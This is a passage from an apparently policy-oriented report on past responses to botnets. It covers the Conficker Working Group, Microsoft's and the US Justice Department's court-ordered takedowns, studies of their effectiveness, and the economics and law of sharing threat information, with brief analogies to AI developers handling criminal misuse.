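The worm's randomly generated domain names sometimes matched ones that already had owners. One of the names for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, and traffic from millions of infected machines could have slowed its website or knocked it offline. The airline redirected the address to one of the group's sinkholes. In other cases members had to work out whether a site belonged to a legitimate business, an independent researcher or a criminal. They wrongly shut down a few legitimate sites and restored them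 when the owners complained. The Rendon Group reported that this was rare, but no outside body was checking, and the count would miss owners who didn't know whom to complain to. Some analysts said China took over names that already had owners without investigating them first.

People tolerated much of what the group did because the situation was new. One security expert told Piscitello that "in the first example of breaking the rules, you're given some leeway", and expected less tolerance the second time. ICANN then created a formal procedure for registries facing a security emergency to request a temporary waiver of a specific contract term.

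### Three hundred people on a mailing list

The coalition began as an email list for nine people. Most of the early members knew each other from previous work, and they admitted others when an existing member vouched for them. FIRST admitted members through formal nominations and votes, but the working group had no time for that. By late March at least 300 people were on the list, and some members feared that Conficker's author was one of them.

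There is no public evidence that Conficker's author had inside access to the coalition, although the quick response to each defensive move looks suspicious. The author could have learned a lot by reading the news, since Microsoft had announced in a press release that the group was blocking domains. The author also followed published research closely. Version B of the worm used a cryptographic method published only about two months earlier.

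In mid-March the group split into smaller teams for malware analysis, domain registration, sinkhole data and other tasks, with about a dozen people making the main decisions. Setting up new mailing lists let the group vet members again. Nearly everyone interviewed thought the split was right and should have come sooner, though some members, including leaders, lost track of what the other teams were doing.

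Relying on friends also kept useful people out. One researcher who joined more than a month late said "nobody invited us". And the group couldn't stay closed if it wanted to help victims. It had no say over whose machines were infected, so it eventually had to give information to internet providers it had no particular reason to trust.

### Who gets the credit, and who gets the data

Many members worked for rival antivirus companies or registries, or competed for academic recognition. On 6 February a trade website reported that Kaspersky Lab and OpenDNS, which runs a domain look-up service, were planning to register Conficker's domain names. Other members accused the two companies of claiming credit for everyone's work. Microsoft asked the group to keep quiet until the joint announcement six days later, but some members kept talking to reporters. Others asked why they couldn't do the same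 when colleagues were briefing governments and paying clients.

The sinkhole data caused a more serious conflict of interest. A security company could use a list of infected machines to find potential customers, and some firms did register domain names to collect data and sell clean-up work. A criminal could use the same list to find computers with weak defences. The group therefore moved the data to Georgia Tech, a university that most members regarded as neutral, and drew up agreements on who could use it. This kept the companies sharing, though several researchers complained that hardly anyone made full use of the data afterwards.

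The Rendon Group recommends keeping such data with a trusted neutral party from the start. It also recommends that members settle the rules on sharing, use and credit early, with a way to check that people follow them. The working group had argued over these rules during the emergency, when it had more urgent work to do.

Despite all this, the companies cooperated. Their own customers were at risk, and a firm that stayed out could have missed out on the data and looked bad in public. Conficker was also unusually well suited to cooperation, because blocking a domain name protected every company's customers and gave no member an advantage.

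### Little came back from government

The US government learned a great deal from the working group but shared very little in return. Members individually briefed contacts at the FBI, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, often without telling each other. US-CERT, the government's response team, had no members on the mailing list until mid-March. One interviewee described the government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Police forces from several countries joined the mailing lists to follow events, but could not or would not contribute formally.

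That is a little unfair, since the government funded the research at SRI International, where Porras and colleagues analyzed the worm. But members were angry to discover that officials had copied their findings word for word into classified briefings without naming the source. Besides being rude, this was a practical problem because some of the early analysis needed a second opinion, and an official who saw the same claim in two unattributed documents might think that two teams had confirmed it.

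The report recommends an official route for alerting the government, because relying on friendships had left agencies with different information. It also recommends that information flow both ways. Members disagreed about how much more the government should do. Several thought American leadership would have made it harder to work with other countries, and China's help in particular might have been difficult to get if Washington had asked for it.

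### Contained, with the author still free

All but one of the interviewees thought the group had succeeded, at least with qualifications, in slowing the worm and preventing a major attack. The claim is reasonable for versions A and B, because millions of infected machines kept requesting instructions and, apart from the mistakes in March, received none. It is much weaker for version C, because the worm's author sent those machines new software in April. In the slides for *Conficker Summary and Review*, Piscitello likewise judged that the response had made things harder for the operators without putting them "out of business".

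It is also unclear how hard the worm's author was trying. Bekker (2019), in *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned*, summarises an article by the journalist Mark Bowden, who wrote that most experts had come to blame Ukrainian criminals who wanted a platform for theft and attracted far more attention than they wanted. If so, the publicity may have protected people as much as the blocking did. But the working group generated much of that publicity, so it deserves some credit either way.

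The police were responsible for catching the worm's author, and the reward doesn't seem to have helped. In 2011 the FBI and police in several other countries arrested people connected with a $72 million fake-antivirus business that had used Conficker. A decade after the worm appeared, F-Secure's *What we've learned from 10 years of the Conficker mystery* still described its authorship as unsolved.

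The effort drew attention away from other threats. When asked whether the same people could have handled two such threats at once, one interviewee said that Zeus, a botnet used to steal bank details, had grown so big partly because "we were all working on Conficker".

### Six years of cleaning up

Members were harshest about the effort to clean infected machines, which they called an "absolute failure" and "barely even touched". At least five million computers were still infected when the interviews took place. Internet providers could identify the owners, but the group contacted providers haphazardly, and no one was paying to clean the internet as a whole. Rodney Joffe, who chaired the group, also complained that laws against running a program on someone's computer without permission stopped defenders from releasing a cure.

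Several countries set up national programmes to do this work. Typically a centre collects data on infected machines, passes it to internet providers so they can tell customers, and offers removal tools or a helpline. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tested whether the programmes made a difference, using Conficker sinkhole records for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. Conficker suited this test because its author had abandoned it, so changes in infection numbers mostly reflected how fast people cleaned or replaced their computers.

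Counting network addresses could overstate the number of infected computers. German internet providers typically gave a customer a new address every day, so one infected computer could look like seven over a week, while a Dutch customer might keep the same address for months. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted the addresses seen in each hour and divided by the number of broadband subscribers in the country. They then fitted a curve to each country's figures, with growth up to a peak followed by decline at a steady percentage rate.

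In the median country, infections fell by 0.9 percent a week, or 37 percent a year. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, and in many countries infections declined more slowly than the use of the old versions of Windows that the worm infected.

Seven of the countries had national programmes: Australia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Their infections did not decline noticeably faster than those elsewhere. The p-value was 0.54, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur by chance more than half the time if the programmes had no effect.

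This doesn't prove the programmes were useless. With only seven countries, such a test could easily miss a modest benefit. Germany's centre opened only in 2010, after much of the country's work on Conficker was over. People involved in the German and Dutch programmes said they had sent Conficker data to internet providers, which may have decided that a botnet with no operator wasn't worth the expense.

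If the providers did decide that, they were probably wrong. Asghari and colleagues found that about 15 percent of the addresses recorded for GameOver Zeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker data. Shared and changing addresses may inflate that figure, but a day-by-day comparison still gave 6 percent. A computer that has had Conficker for years is likely to be vulnerable to other malware too.

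Differences between countries had more to do with software piracy and general technological development, which together explained 78 percent of the variation in peak infection levels. Countries with high piracy rates had peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with low rates and the same level of development. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable the software. Asghari and colleagues recommend installing security updates by default on every machine, including those with pirated copies, which requires no action from the owner.

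Notifying people is harder work. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were infected again soon after cleaning their computers. Both providers nonetheless had relatively low infection peaks. So did Finland, where the national response team, the telecoms regulator and the main providers had been notifying customers since 2005. Finland is also rich and has little pirated software, so the notices may not fully explain its low peak.

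## 2010–2014: companies and prosecutors turn to court orders

Some registries had refused to block Conficker's domain names without a court order. In February 2010 Microsoft obtained a court order against another botnet, Waledac, which could send 1.5 billion spam emails a day. Lawyers had reportedly never tried this against a botnet before (ABA Journal, *Wielding Sealed TRO, Microsoft Shuts Down 270+ Web Addresses*). Over the next four years Microsoft repeated the method against bigger targets, and the US Justice Department developed its own version.

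### Suing 27 strangers

Waledac's infected machines used 277 domain names to reach each other and get instructions, and Microsoft wanted to take all the names offline at once. A warning letter would not have forced anyone to act quickly, and ICANN's procedure for disputed names would have given the botnet's operators time to register new ones. An ordinary lawsuit would have warned the operators, because defendants normally hear about a case before the judge rules. Defendants have a right to that notice, but a botnet's operators would use it to move the botnet and destroy evidence, according to the slides in ICANN's *DNS Abuse*.

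Microsoft therefore asked for an ex parte order, which a judge grants before the other side has heard about the case. Hiller (2015), in *Civil Cyberconflict*, followed the suit through the court files:

1. Microsoft filed a complaint under seal, which kept it out of public view. It sued 27 "John Does", the name American courts use for people nobody has identified yet. Microsoft knew only what they had entered when registering the domain names, and some of those details were probably false.

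2. It asked a federal judge in Virginia for a temporary restraining order without notice. The rules allow this if sworn evidence shows that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the defendants could respond, and if the plaintiff's lawyer explains why nobody should warn them. Microsoft cited a 1979 case in which Louis Vuitton had won such an order because the defendants could otherwise have disposed of the evidence.

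3. On 22 February the judge ordered VeriSign, the company that runs the .com registry, to lock the names, remove them from the directory and preserve any evidence. They were offline within 48 hours.

4. Only then did Microsoft tell the defendants. Within another day it had served papers on the registrants with Chinese addresses. It also emailed every address on file and put the documents on a public website.

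5. The order gave Microsoft 14 days. To keep the names offline for longer, it had to go back to court, where the defendants could object. None of the botnet's operators did, and in October 2010 Microsoft won the names by default.

Microsoft had named some extra defendants in case the criminals had hijacked somebody's domain. This proved sensible when Stephen Paluck came forward as the owner of debtbgonesite.com. He said he had handed control of it to someone else and knew nothing about a botnet. Microsoft bought the domain from him and helped clean his computer, but he could object only after the domain had gone offline.

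### What Microsoft had lost

To sue over a crime, a company has to show that the crime injured it and that the law provides a remedy for that injury.

Microsoft sued mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The act is mostly a criminal law against hacking, but it also lets victims sue, for instance when their losses reach $5,000. Microsoft alleged that Waledac's operators had broken into Microsoft's computers and those of its customers. It also sued for trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property, because the break-ins and the spam had harmed its systems. Microsoft's *Cracking Down on Botnets* reported about 651 million attempted spam connections from Waledac to Hotmail accounts in under three weeks of December 2009.

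The trademark claim was based on some of the spam, which seemed to come from Microsoft, and on a fake security program that the botnet's operators passed off as a Microsoft product. Thousands of customers complained to the company, many believing that Windows was at fault.

An AI developer would often have a weaker case. When a criminal uses a model to rob a retailer, the retailer suffers most of the harm, and the developer may lose only computing time. The developer has its own claim if someone steals an access key, and Microsoft later sued over stolen access to its AI services. Developers could also bring the victims into the case. When Microsoft sued the operators of botnets built with the Zeus malware in 2012, the banks' threat-sharing centre, FS-ISAC, and a payments association joined as plaintiffs, so the judge heard about the banks' losses as well as Microsoft's.

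### Taking Rustock's servers

Rustock was a much larger spam botnet, with more than a million infected computers. Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011) explains that these computers connected to the IP addresses of particular servers, so locking domain names would not have cut them off. Microsoft had found 96 of the command servers in the United States and wanted to seize them.

The judge asked what authority a court had over hosting companies and registries that were not defendants. Microsoft pointed to the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue the orders they need to make their decisions effective. Courts had used it to make telephone companies help with wiretaps. For the seizure, Microsoft relied on trademark law, which allows a court to seize counterfeit goods, and records of who made and sold them, without warning the counterfeiter. The judge agreed, but added a handwritten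 note requiring strict compliance with that law.

In March 2011 US marshals removed the servers, accompanied by Microsoft's lawyers and experts, who identified the right machines. The spam stopped almost immediately, with one monitor's count falling from 1,000–2,000 Rustock emails a second to one or two. Microsoft's *Initial Revelations and Results of the Rustock Takedown* (2011) reports that the defendants did not appear at the next hearing.

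The number of infected machines fell more slowly. Microsoft counted more than 1.6 million at the end of March and just over 700,000 in June, according to eWeek's *Rustock Botnet Size Nearly Halved Since Server Takedown*. The court order against Waledac had cut off that botnet's communications but left most of its machines infected, and their number fell even more slowly. Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010) reported that communications within the botnet were still cut off six months after the takedown. But eWeek's *Microsoft Scores Court Victory Against Waledac Botnet* gives 64,000 infected addresses in late July 2010 and 58,000 at the end of August, a fall of only 9 percent.

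The fall in Rustock's spam is also weak evidence about spam in general. When McColo, a hosting company popular with criminals, went offline in 2008, spam dropped by about two-thirds, then returned to its old level as the botnets' operators found new hosts.

### Coreflood and the stop command

In April 2011 the Justice Department acted against Coreflood, a network of infected computers whose operators had spent about a decade recording people's passwords and stealing from their bank accounts. Krebs on Security (2011) reported that they had collected more than 500 gigabytes of banking credentials and other data. The department filed a civil complaint against 13 unnamed defendants and executed criminal seizure warrants at the same time. The FBI seized five command servers and 29 domain names and put its own servers in their place. When an infected machine in the United States contacted the FBI's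 server for instructions, the server sent back a command for the malware to stop running.

Coreflood was an old botnet whose machines did not check who had sent a command, as Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) points out. Conficker's machines would have ignored a command that lacked the digital signature of Conficker's author.

The judge allowed the FBI to send the command only to computers it reasonably believed to be in the United States. The FBI could record each machine's network address and port and the time of the connection, but could not read anything on the machine. Part of the legal basis was "community caretaking", an American doctrine that covers police work done to protect the public rather than to gather evidence.

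The command disabled Coreflood but did not uninstall it, according to CIO's *Court order cripples Coreflood botnet, says FBI*. The FBI needed written consent from a computer's owner to remove it. The agency passed most victims' addresses to their internet providers and wrote directly to those it could identify, including 17 state or local agencies, three airports and about 20 hospitals and health companies.

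Within two weeks, the department told the court that the number of infected computers in the United States had fallen by about 90 percent. Some of that drop probably came from machines where the malware was dormant, but neither of Microsoft's first two suits had worked nearly as fast. The stop command is the obvious explanation for the difference.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, welcomed Coreflood's removal but thought the FBI had taken too great a risk with other people's computers. Its representative said that if nothing went badly wrong, this would be partly "sheer luck". In an informal survey, some security specialists wanted the FBI to go further and clean the machines without asking. Zeitlin (2015), in *Botnet Takedowns and the Fourth Amendment*, concluded that the government could have been more intrusive without carrying out a search or seizure in the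 constitutional sense. American police later removed malware remotely in other cases, including Qakbot.

### Gameover Zeus: charges and injunctions together

The infected machines in the Gameover Zeus botnet passed commands to each other, so nobody could shut it down by replacing a few servers. Between 2011 and 2014, its operators infected 500,000 to one million computers and stole more than $100 million, mostly by redirecting bank transfers. They also used the botnet to install the CryptoLocker ransomware.

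The June 2014 operation combined tools that earlier takedowns had used separately. Prosecutors charged one of the leaders, a Russian, and obtained civil orders that let them stop the infected machines from communicating with one another and with the criminals' servers. Foreign police and the security firm Dell SecureWorks took part, as did Microsoft, which did not sue anyone this time. Boscovich (2014), the lawyer in charge of Microsoft's botnet suits, told the Senate in *Taking Down Botnets* that the company had analysed the peer-to-peer network and developed a way to clean the computers.

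Leslie Caldwell, who headed the Justice Department's criminal division, gave the results at the same hearing in July. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Taking Down Botnets* (2018), the criminals had still not regained control of the botnet and CryptoLocker was not working, but infections had fallen by only 30 percent, the same pattern as with Waledac. Unlike Microsoft's suits, the criminal charge exposed a named suspect to arrest if he travelled to a country where police would act on it. Joseph Demarest of the FBI said that other criminals had begun to worry about travelling.

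Caldwell also noted that the law let the government get a civil injunction against fraud or wiretapping but not against a botnet that only knocked websites offline. A company hurt by such a botnet could seek an injunction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so in this respect Microsoft had more power than the prosecutors.

### Other people's sinkholes

By 2012 many security researchers were running their own sinkholes to study botnets and find victims. In March of that year, Microsoft used its Zeus suit to take over some of the domains the researchers were using. Fox-IT, a Dutch security firm, complained that Microsoft had also used information from a private mailing list without its authors' permission and had interfered with criminal investigations. Microsoft's lawyer replied that, to get an ex parte order, the company had to tell as few people as possible.

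Secrecy keeps criminals from moving their servers, but it also keeps other defenders from pointing out that one of the targets is theirs. Members of the Conficker group had shared their lists of domain names, but some of them worried that the worm's author was also reading the lists.

In June 2013, Microsoft moved against more than 1,400 botnets built with Citadel, another kit for stealing bank passwords, and some of the domains it seized again belonged to researchers. CircleID's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing on Botnet Takedowns* (2014) argues that neither seizure hurt the general public, because only botnets used the domains, though police in other countries may have lost sight of suspects. The seizures may have hurt the public a little, since a researcher whose sinkhole stops receiving traffic can no longer warn the victims who were connecting to it. Microsoft did pass its own data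 to internet providers and response teams, and by 2013 it was emailing 44 organisations in 38 countries. How much the emails helped a victim depended on whether the victim's provider received them.

In the Citadel case Microsoft also had permission to change what happened on victims' computers. Its servers could send a file that stopped the malware and unblocked antivirus websites. If a computer was still infected after two weeks, Microsoft could lock the browser onto a warning page for 20 minutes, during which the user could reach only antivirus sites. For owners who still did not act, it could do this every five hours for one day a week. Microsoft relied on the licence that all Windows users accept, whereas the FBI had asked Coreflood's victims for written consent before removing anything.

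A Swiss researcher objected that changing a computer's settings without the owner's consent breaks the law in most countries. Hiller answers that Microsoft had a judge's approval. This is a good answer for computers in the United States but a weaker one for computers elsewhere, because an American judge has no obvious authority over them.

An AI developer can cause the same trouble without going to court, by banning an account that the police or another company is watching. The criminal then learns that someone has noticed, and the investigators can no longer watch the account.

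### Legitimate customers at No-IP

Some companies let customers create names under a shared domain, which helps people whose home network address keeps changing. Criminals use these services too, so one domain can contain thousands of names used by botnets alongside many innocent ones.

Microsoft first dealt with such a domain in September 2012. The Nitol botnet, which Microsoft had discovered while testing new computers bought in China, was using a Chinese domain, 3322.org. A court gave Microsoft control of the whole domain, and Microsoft blocked about 70,000 malicious names under it and left the rest working. Over 16 days it blocked 609 million connections from more than 7.6 million addresses and let through almost 35 million legitimate requests. The owner then settled and got the domain back after agreeing to block malicious names with help from China's national response team.

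In 2014 Microsoft tried something similar with 22 domains belonging to No-IP, a larger service of the same kind. This time Microsoft's systems could not handle the legitimate traffic, and about five million legitimate users reportedly lost service. Within days Microsoft returned the domains and settled with No-IP's parent company, Vitalwerks.

An ex parte order made sense for Waledac because its operators would have disappeared if anyone had warned them. A business with millions of ordinary customers is unlikely to do that. Warning the business carries some risk, because its staff might tip off a criminal customer, but the business could also have told Microsoft how much traffic to expect.

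The Senate hearing took place two weeks later. Boscovich wrote in his testimony that Microsoft works hard to avoid disrupting legitimate traffic, and did not mention No-IP. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who chaired the hearing, sent him written questions afterwards. When the committee printed the record four years later, Boscovich still had not answered them, despite several reminders.

### Did the orders list the right domains?

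Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013), in *Beheading Hydras*, tested Microsoft's takedowns of Kelihos (a spam botnet it had attacked in 2011), one group of Zeus botnets, and 3322.org. They began with the domain names in the court papers. They then used a large North American internet provider's records of past look-ups to find every server those names had pointed to in the week before the takedown, and every other name that had pointed to the same servers. Criminals often give one server several names, so this can reveal names that investigators missed.

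It can also catch innocent websites that share a hosting company with a criminal. The researchers therefore discarded the 10,000 most popular sites and picked out two groups from the rest: domains that known malware had looked up, and domains that an automated system scored as probably malicious. They also ran samples of the malware in a laboratory while making its domains appear not to exist, to find out whether it had a fallback.

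To measure what a takedown had missed, they divided each group's median number of daily look-ups by the median for the names the takedown had covered. A ratio of 1 means the two received equal traffic, and a ratio well above 1 suggests that the takedown missed a lot of malicious traffic.

| Takedown | Names linked to known malware | Names scored as probably malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Kelihos (2011) | 0.9 | 5.7 |
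| Zeus (2012) | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 3322.org (2012) | 13.8 | 19.0 |

The 3322.org takedown had the worst results, because Microsoft redirected only names ending in 3322.org while criminals were reaching the same servers through many others. The takedown also helped criminals using any malicious 3322.org names that Microsoft failed to spot, because Microsoft was now providing fast, reliable look-ups for them.

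In the Kelihos case, the court order covered the important domain names, but the malware could also pass commands directly between infected machines. New versions appeared soon afterwards, and the operators may have used those direct connections to rebuild.

The last column is uncertain because a low reputation score does not prove that a domain is malicious, and the researchers had no independent list to check their results against. When they repeated the Zeus analysis with a different database, the ratio for probably malicious names dropped from 3.9 to 1.01, which would mean that Microsoft had missed very little. They describe the two sets of results as largely consistent, which overstates the agreement. They did not repeat the 3322.org analysis, but its gap is large enough that a better database would probably not close it.

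Nadji and colleagues then examined 45 botnets that were active in April 2013. In 42 of them, the malware had no backup that could survive the loss of its domain names, so they expected that seizing all the domains at once would work. But this prediction covers only the malware as it was that month, and an operator who sees other botnets taken down can add such a backup.

Their data came from Damballa, a security firm that publicly criticised Microsoft's takedowns. Dittrich's *Response to “How Microsoft Appointed Itself Sheriff of the Internet” (Part 2)* accused Damballa of a double standard. Zeus was a kit that many criminals bought to build separate botnets, so nobody could take down "Zeus" as a whole, and it was unfair to blame Microsoft for failing to do so.

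### Only one side in court

The judges did impose safeguards. They required sworn evidence, made the first orders temporary and let defendants object later. In the Zeus case, the court told Microsoft to pay registries for their work and not to read the content of the traffic it received. It instructed everyone to interfere as little as possible with normal operations. It ordered American registries to act but only "respectfully" requested the help of foreign ones.

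Botnet operators usually didn't appear in court to argue that a judge had stretched trademark law, so Microsoft's legal theories went largely untested, and each unopposed victory became a precedent for the next. By 2012 Microsoft was telling a judge that such orders were "not uncommon" and citing three it had obtained itself.

Having no opponent in court mattered even more for the technical facts. No independent expert checked whether the lists of domains included researchers' sinkholes, or whether Microsoft's servers could carry No-IP's traffic. The 3322.org order also covered names "later determined to be associated with malware activity", and a judge did not have to approve each addition.

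Nadji and colleagues also found that Microsoft was sinkholing more Zeus domains than the court order listed, and had started before 25 March 2012, the date they give for the takedown. The early start may have been authorized, since Hiller cites a restraining order dated 19 March. The extra domains are harder to explain, and apparently nobody was responsible for checking Microsoft's actions against what the judge had allowed.

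One proposal is a standing procedure with independent arbitrators, modelled on the one ICANN uses for trademark disputes, which handled more than 2,500 cases in its first year at lower cost than the courts. Defenders would have one place to register their sinkholes, and the arbitrators could check for clashes without revealing the plans to everyone. The idea is good, but the trademark procedure gives a domain's holder notice and time to reply, so a version for botnets would need the secrecy that Microsoft went to court to get.

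### Should a company be doing this?

Supporters of private suits argue that police have few investigators for this work and can seldom arrest someone in another country, while a civil suit can cut off a botnet without identifying anyone. Hiller stresses that Microsoft asked a judge before acting and had to explain publicly who was being harmed and why its remedy was justified. By contrast, Dittrich lists no standard of proof for security companies that act on their own intelligence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *To Get to Zero Botnets, Don’t Wait for Governments to Lead* adds that private companies can do nearly everything a takedown requires except arrest people.

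Boscovich also argues that repeated takedowns eventually make botnets not worth running, because criminals must pay to rebuild each time. The evidence for this is thin. Microsoft could show that particular botnets had stopped working, but not that fewer criminals were starting new ones. According to Hiller, Microsoft had apparently never collected damages from a botnet's operator either.

The best argument against private enforcement is that companies may choose targets to suit their own interests and are hard to hold accountable for mistakes. Microsoft sued over Bamital, a botnet that generated fake clicks on advertisements, partly because it was costing Microsoft's advertising business millions of dollars. Boscovich said the company was "not a charitable corporation". A botnet that hurts only people without a rich corporate ally might never be taken to court. In *Public-Private Cybersecurity*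 (2017), the law professor Kristen Eichensehr argued that companies that disrupt botnets are doing work much like the government's, but that the usual ways of holding contractors to public standards don't fit because the government has not hired them.

Other critics care more about results. One, in Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics*, suspects that some companies do takedowns for marketing, and wants faster, more systematic operations that also take down backup channels and gather evidence against the botnets' operators.

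Involving the police answers only some of these objections. The FBI coordinated with Microsoft on Citadel, but researchers still lost their sinkholes. The suits worked best where criminals controlled everything Microsoft seized, as with Rustock's servers. They were much riskier where criminals and ordinary customers shared a service, as they do with an AI model. But an AI developer can close one customer's account without affecting the others, which Microsoft could not do at No-IP because it did not run the service.

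Private suits also depended on geography. VeriSign and ICANN were American, so an American judge could order action against a domain name wherever its owner lived. Power over domain names was not enough to stop ZeroAccess, a click-fraud botnet that Microsoft sued over in November 2013, because its 18 main servers were in five European countries. The judge could order 45 American internet providers to block traffic to the servers, but could only ask the European hosts to disconnect them. When the operators switched to new addresses, German investigators and Europol, the EU's police agency, tracked those down too, and the operators then sent the infected machines a last message that read "White Flag".

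## 2014–2026: laws and rules to make competitors share

From 2014 the US government tried to encourage security companies to tell their rivals what they had learned about criminals, by reducing the legal risk of sharing. Judges, who could order a registry to lock a botnet's domain names, were not going to order this kind of sharing. Economists had already explained why encouragement might not be enough. Some security companies went further than the government and founded a group whose members had to contribute.

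### Why a company keeps quiet

When the government promoted ISACs, the industry sharing centres, it mostly assumed that companies would use them. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, examined that assumption with a model of two firms. Each firm decides how much to spend on security and shares some fraction of what it learns. Firm 1 tries to keep this total as low as possible:

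P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂) · L₁ + x₁

Here x₁ is what firm 1 spends, and L₁ is what a break-in would cost it. P₁ is the probability of a break-in, which falls as firm 1 spends more and as it receives more from firm 2. The amount it receives is firm 2's spending, x₂, times the fraction firm 2 shares, θ₂.

If somebody could enforce sharing for free, both firms would be better off. Each would spend less, because the other's knowledge would replace some of its own work. But they might not be safer, since a firm might cut its spending by more than the shared knowledge made up for. Together they would still spend too little, because neither firm counts the benefit to the other.

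Gordon and colleagues conclude that two firms free to choose how much to share will both share nothing. If firm 1 shares more, firm 2 can spend less on its own security, and then it has less knowledge to share in return. Firm 1 ends up worse off for having shared, and the same would happen to firm 2. The researchers deliberately left out a more obvious reason not to share: a company may gain customers when a rival is breached.

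They suggest charging each member for the losses that other members actually suffer, and paying each member a fixed sum equal to the losses expected if everyone shared fully. A firm would then care about its rival's break-ins as much as its own. But the sharing body would have to verify every member's losses and understand its defences, and companies are reluctant to give that information.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, were more hopeful. In their model, customers care about security, so sharing can make a whole industry's products more attractive. If that effect is large enough, rivals gain from sharing, and they gain most when they are large and sell similar products. Sharing by one firm also encourages the other to share, and there is more sharing when one firm commits first than when both decide at the same time.

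Customers pay for part of this gain, because in the model sharing also reduces price competition. Gal-Or and Ghose still find that sharing leaves society better off, and they say sharing bodies should not be allowed to coordinate prices. Their result weakens if security costs rise with sales, because shared information then lowers the rival's costs, the rival cuts its prices, and free riding returns.

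The two models differ mainly in their assumptions about customers. Gal-Or and Ghose's assumption is plausible for banks, since a customer who reads about one robbed bank may worry about all of them. It is less plausible where customers can easily tell which company failed. Both models assume that companies tell the truth about what they share.

Companies also had practical reasons to be cautious about sharing. In January 2003 the security firm NGSS cut ties with CERT/CC, the response team in Pittsburgh, and accused it of passing details of software flaws to third parties who might be NGSS's competitors. A hacker also intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list, according to Gal-Or and Ghose.

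### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose two rival companies each learn one useful thing about attackers every month. A company that shares what it learned loses 4, in staff time, legal advice and possible embarrassment, and its rival gains 10.

If both companies share, each gains 10 − 4 = 6, and if neither does, both get nothing. A company that stays silent while its rival shares gets 10, and the rival loses 4. In any single month, a company does better by 4 if it stays silent, whatever its rival does, so two self-interested companies end up with nothing when they could have had 6 each.

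Most companies expect to deal with each other again. Suppose each one shares until the other stops, and then stops for good. Let d be the value of a benefit next month relative to the same benefit this month. It is less than 1 because people prefer benefits sooner and because the arrangement might end. Sharing indefinitely is worth 6 + 6d + 6d² + … = 6/(1 − d). Stopping is worth 10 this month and nothing afterwards. Sharing is therefore at least as good if 6/(1 − d) ≥ 10, or d ≥ 0.4.

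That threshold is the cost divided by the benefit. If legal risk raises the cost from 4 to 8, the threshold rises to 0.8. Both companies would still gain 2 a month from sharing, but they would keep sharing only if they expected a long relationship.

This assumes that the rival notices silence after one month. In practice, the rival might wait longer, because a quiet company may just have found nothing. If the rival takes two months to react, the silent company collects 10 twice, and the threshold becomes the square root of the earlier figure.

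| Cost of sharing | Rival reacts after one month | Rival reacts after two months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

A government can make sharing less burdensome, and a sharing body can make it easier to notice when a company doesn't share. Neither guarantees cooperation, because two companies that each expect the other to share nothing have no reason to start.

### Lowering the legal risk

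Some companies feared that sharing information with rivals would look like collusion. In April 2014 the two US antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A malware fingerprint or a server's address is technical and reveals very little to a competitor about prices, output or business plans. The Justice Department had told an electricity research institute much the same in 2000.

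The 2014 statement explained how the agencies meant to use their discretion, but it did not bind the courts or stop a customer from suing. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had cited in the statement, but they did not withdraw the statement itself at that time. Rival AI developers now have antitrust worries that go beyond technical indicators.

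Congress offered firmer protection in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Three years later it created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs the government's side of the sharing. The Act and the agency have the same initials, which has caused some trouble.

The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", which it defines as information necessary to describe or identify certain features of an attack. These include:

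- probing of a network for weaknesses;
- a security flaw, or a method of exploiting one;
- a method of tricking a legitimate user into letting the attacker in;
- the attacker's remote control of infected machines;
- the harm an incident caused, including a description of the stolen data.

In the case of the robbed retailer, the flaw in the shop software and the address of the server that received the data clearly count as indicators. The stolen records would not, because nobody needs them to describe the attack. Whether the criminal's prompts count is less clear.

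The definition also requires a threat to computer systems or the information on them. The Act would therefore give little help to a company that warns its rivals about a fraudster who only writes persuasive letters, or about someone researching a weapon.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) summarises the Act's other provisions. Companies may share indicators with each other and with the government. If they follow the Act's rules, nobody can sue them for sharing, and the exchange does not break antitrust law. The antitrust protection does not cover fixing prices or dividing up a market. Federal and state freedom of information laws do not apply to what companies give the government.

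In return, a company must remove personal information before sharing an indicator, but only information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. It can leave in the email address that an attacker used to send malware, but it would normally have to delete the name of the customer who received the malware. Privacy was a main concern when Congress debated the bill. According to the Congressional Research Service, recent inspector general reviews have not found that anyone shared personal information in breach of the Act.

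The Act also limits what officials may do with the information. Police may use it for some purposes, such as preventing a death or prosecuting identity theft. Regulators may use it to inform new security rules, but not to punish a company for its lawful activities. A bank can therefore describe an attack without giving its regulator evidence for a fine. The Frontier Model Forum has described the same fear of penalties among AI companies.

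In the illustration's terms, Congress tried to lower the cost of sharing from 8 back towards 4. It could not reduce the remaining 4, because sharing still takes staff time and details can still leak. The Act also created no duty to share, so a company could legally receive information without sharing any.

### A group where everyone has to contribute

The Cyber Threat Alliance requires members to contribute threat data to stay in, so they can't only receive what others share. Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec, which sell competing security products, formed it in 2014 and made it an independent nonprofit in 2017. At first, each member had to supply at least 1,000 new malware samples a day. The alliance later adopted a points system that gives more credit for context, such as how the attacker used a file. Members also show each other some of their research before publishing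 it, so that all their customers are protected when it comes out.

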